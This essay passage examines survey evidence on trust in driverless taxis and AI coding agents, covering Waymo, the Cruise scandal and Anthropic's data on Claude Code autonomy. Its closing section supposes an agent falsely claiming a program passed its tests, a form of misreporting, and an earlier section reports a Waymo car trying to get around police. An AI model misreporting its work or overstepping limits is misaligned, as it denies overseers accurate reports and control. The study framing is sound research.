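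Self-selection could account for the whole gap. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 72% of adults who had ridden felt comfortable, compared with 21% of those who had not. Only 7% of adults had ridden, so comfortable riders made up 5% of all adults, while comfortable non-riders made up 20%. All the comfortable riders could therefore have felt that way before their first ride.

In a 2023 survey by J.D. Power, 47% of riders in self-driving cars said they had gained trust during a ride. But J.D. Power described these riders as early adopters of new technology, and a ride might do less to reassure someone who is afraid of the cars.

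People who live among driverless taxis but have never used one are a fairer comparison, because most of them did not choose to have the cars on their streets. J.D. Power found that 34% of them were confident, 14 points above the national figure. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* describes a survey of more than 3,000 people in which 52% of those in areas that Waymo serves thought driverless taxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Among parents, 30% in Waymo's areas would let their children ride in one, compared with 12% elsewhere.

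But companies choose where to operate, and so far they have mostly chosen large, prosperous cities, where people may have been more favourable to the cars from the start. Researchers could address this by surveying the same cities before and after the cars arrive, and they could also ask residents what they have seen the cars do. Someone who crosses the road in front of the cars every day has good evidence of how they treat pedestrians, but the existing surveys can't show whether that evidence changed anyone's opinion or whether people just got used to the cars.

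#### Safe from harassment, not from crashes

A survey of 1,280 people in Los Angeles County comes closer to separating conduct from competence, because it covered two kinds of safety. USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* (2026) reports that 23% of residents considered driverless taxis safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for services with a driver, such as Uber. Almost all of the difference came from women, 21% of whom considered driverless taxis safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for services with a driver.

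Only 9% thought driverless taxis were safe from accidents, the lowest figure for any form of transport, although the figure for services with a driver was close (12%). So residents already think driverless taxis are less likely than human drivers to mistreat them, but they don't trust the taxis' driving. Only 5% had used a driverless taxi in the past year. As with the AI that checked a company's ethics, people seem to trust the car not to mistreat them because it has no driver, rather than because of its record.

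#### Riders still want control

Experience with AI doesn't seem to reduce people's wish to control it. About three-quarters of the people Batur and Pendyala surveyed wanted to be able to take over a driverless car if something went wrong, and as many thought communities should have a say in how transport uses AI. Riders and non-riders were equally likely to hold these views, even though riders were about three times as likely to trust AI-powered transport to be more reliable. If people wanted control because the technology was unfamiliar, riders should want less of it, especially since many of them were probably enthusiasts to begin with.

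### Polls since 2017

For about a decade, the AAA has asked Americans whether they are afraid of self-driving cars. Automotive Fleet, Kelley Blue Book, InsideEVs and *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (Gajanan, 2017) report the results.

| Survey | Afraid |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| 2018 | 73% |
| 2021 | 54% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
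| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

Fear of self-driving cars was lowest in 2021, when very few Americans had any experience of them, and rose sharply as driverless taxis spread. It had also risen in 2018, after several widely reported crashes. The trend since 2023 is more encouraging. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* reports that the share of people who would trust a self-driving car rose from 9% in 2024 to 13% in 2025, though this was still below the 15% of 2022.

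Other long-running surveys also show little sign that people are getting used to driverless cars. James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* reports that in Gallup polls, the share of Americans who thought roads would be safest with all or mostly driverless cars fell from 28% in 2018 to 19% in October 2025, while the share who would own or lease one stayed at 19%. J.D. Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports that confidence has not kept up with growing awareness. According to Auto Dealer Today's *Trust of Autonomous Cars Not Automatic* (2026), the share of vehicle owners who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58%, but J.D. Power's confidence index stayed at 39 out of 100.

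People have become more accepting of the automation in their own cars. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) surveyed about 2,000 drivers a year. Trust grew in systems that steer and control speed while the driver stays in charge, and every worry about them declined. Most newer cars have the features that make up these systems. Trust in self-driving cars and comfort with driverless taxis fell over the same period.

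This suggests that familiarity can increase acceptance, at least when people keep control. But daily use also teaches drivers how well these systems work, so their growing trust may have more to do with the systems' competence.

The AAA Foundation also followed 316 drivers from 2019 or 2020 to 2024 or 2025, asking each time which of six levels of automation they would be most comfortable owning. Its figures imply that about 35% moved to a lower level and 23% to a higher one. Some of this movement is chance, since anyone who starts at the highest level can only move down. The drivers were also not a nationally representative sample. In the full surveys, the share who preferred complete self-driving did not change significantly.

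### Waymo's safety record

The taxis' safety record looks much better than their reputation. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The Daily Upside had earlier reported a similar figure, 81% fewer crashes, when Waymo's cars had driven about 100 million miles.

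Few Americans know or believe this. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) asked 1,112 adults in May whether a driverless car or a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in. Only 7% chose the driverless car, and 65% chose the human driver. If driverless cars became widespread, 34% expected more deaths and injuries on the roads and 21% expected fewer. In one earlier YouGov poll, those figures were 42% and 16%, so opinion may have improved a little.

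We therefore can't learn much from Waymo's record about how a good record affects opinion, because most of the public doesn't know about it. People who hear about it may discount it because the company did the analysis. The question was also about driverless cars in general, so some respondents may have been thinking of other companies' cars.

Even a perfect safety record would not persuade everyone. In a March 2026 survey of 2,081 people, described in hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*, 26% would not consider a driverless taxi under any circumstances, and many remained reluctant when asked to imagine that the cars were completely safe. People respond more strongly to a bad record. Hawkins's *Most people still don't want anything to do with robotaxis* reports that 69% said they were less likely to ride after seeing the crash record of Tesla's driverless taxis. But people who would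 never have ridden anyway could also give this answer, so the share who changed their minds may be far below 69%.

A low crash rate is also mainly evidence of competence. The cars have driven past stopped school buses and made illegal U-turns, which is closer to misconduct. The AAA Foundation thinks these incidents, among others, may have harmed the cars' reputation.

### Cruise and the freeway ban

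The clearest case of misconduct was by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis, rather than by one of its cars. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while pulling over. Cruise withheld information about the dragging from regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, partly for misrepresenting the safety of its cars.

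Fear of driverless cars did not rise after one company's dishonesty, which suggests that the dishonesty did not turn the public against driverless cars in general. The AAA's surveys found 68% afraid in early 2023 and 66% in early 2024. The large increase, from 55% to 68%, came before the accident, as Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reported. J.D. Power's index had also fallen before the accident. *Stakes are High and Consumer Confidence is Fragile for Automated Vehicles* (2023), which J.D. Power published two days after the accident, put the index at 37, down five points since 2021. By 2025 it had risen to 39.

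These surveys could easily have missed a fall of a few points, and many Americans may never have heard of Cruise. The case still suggests that such a scandal damages national opinion much less than one might expect from the spillover experiments, perhaps because participants in those experiments had just read about the misconduct. California's regulators, who knew exactly what Cruise had withheld, reacted far more strongly than the public.

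In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Fortune reported that several had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. The car may have failed to recognise a roadblock, but someone who reads about it driving around the police may think it disregards the law. An incident like this can lower both perceived integrity and perceived competence, even if it resulted from a failure of only one.

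It is too early to say how the ban affected public opinion. *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a poll released six days after the ban, in which residents said they would let Waymo test its cars in the city only with a human behind the wheel. But the poll doesn't show whether they were more favourable before.

In October 2026, YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reported that Americans' impression of Waymo had worsened while more of them were considering using it. Perhaps more people were considering it because the service had become available where they live.

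### Letting an AI agent work unsupervised

Recording what people do avoids some of the problems with asking them how they feel. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes and runs software. Its users can approve each action or let it continue without asking, so their choice is a direct measure of how much autonomy they accept. Anthropic reports that they use it for an average of 20 hours a week, so they have a lot of experience on which to base that choice.

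Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users give the agent more freedom. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it around 750 times did so in over 40%. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work also grew, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, although a typical stretch lasted only about 45 seconds. Anthropic interprets the gradual change as a sign of growing trust.

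Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to switch from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary, a move from approver towards observer in Feng and colleagues' terms. They accept more autonomy but keep a way to stop the agent, like the passengers who want to be able to take over a driverless car.

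This is some of the best evidence that people accept more autonomy with experience, but it has the same weakness as the surveys of riders, which is that people who dislike the agent stop using it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new users let it run without approval, and nobody changes their habits. If all 200 keep using it but only 300 of the other 800 do, the share of users who let it run without approval rises from 20% to 40%. Following the same people over time would show how many change.

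Anthropic points out that some people may have given the agent more freedom simply because they had learned how to change its settings, which originally made it ask for approval of each action. Approving every action can also become a habit rather than a check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests. Now that the agent has more autonomy by default, leaving the settings alone no longer shows caution, and further growth in autonomy will be weaker evidence of trust.

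The data also don't show whether people give the agent more freedom because its programs work or because it behaves well. A user who watches it for 100 hours learns about both. Researchers could separate the two by comparing what users do after the agent makes a programming error and reports it with what they do after it makes the same error but claims that the program passed its tests. If users more often go back to approving every action after the false claim, the agent's honesty affects how much autonomy they accept, regardless of what they think of its programming.
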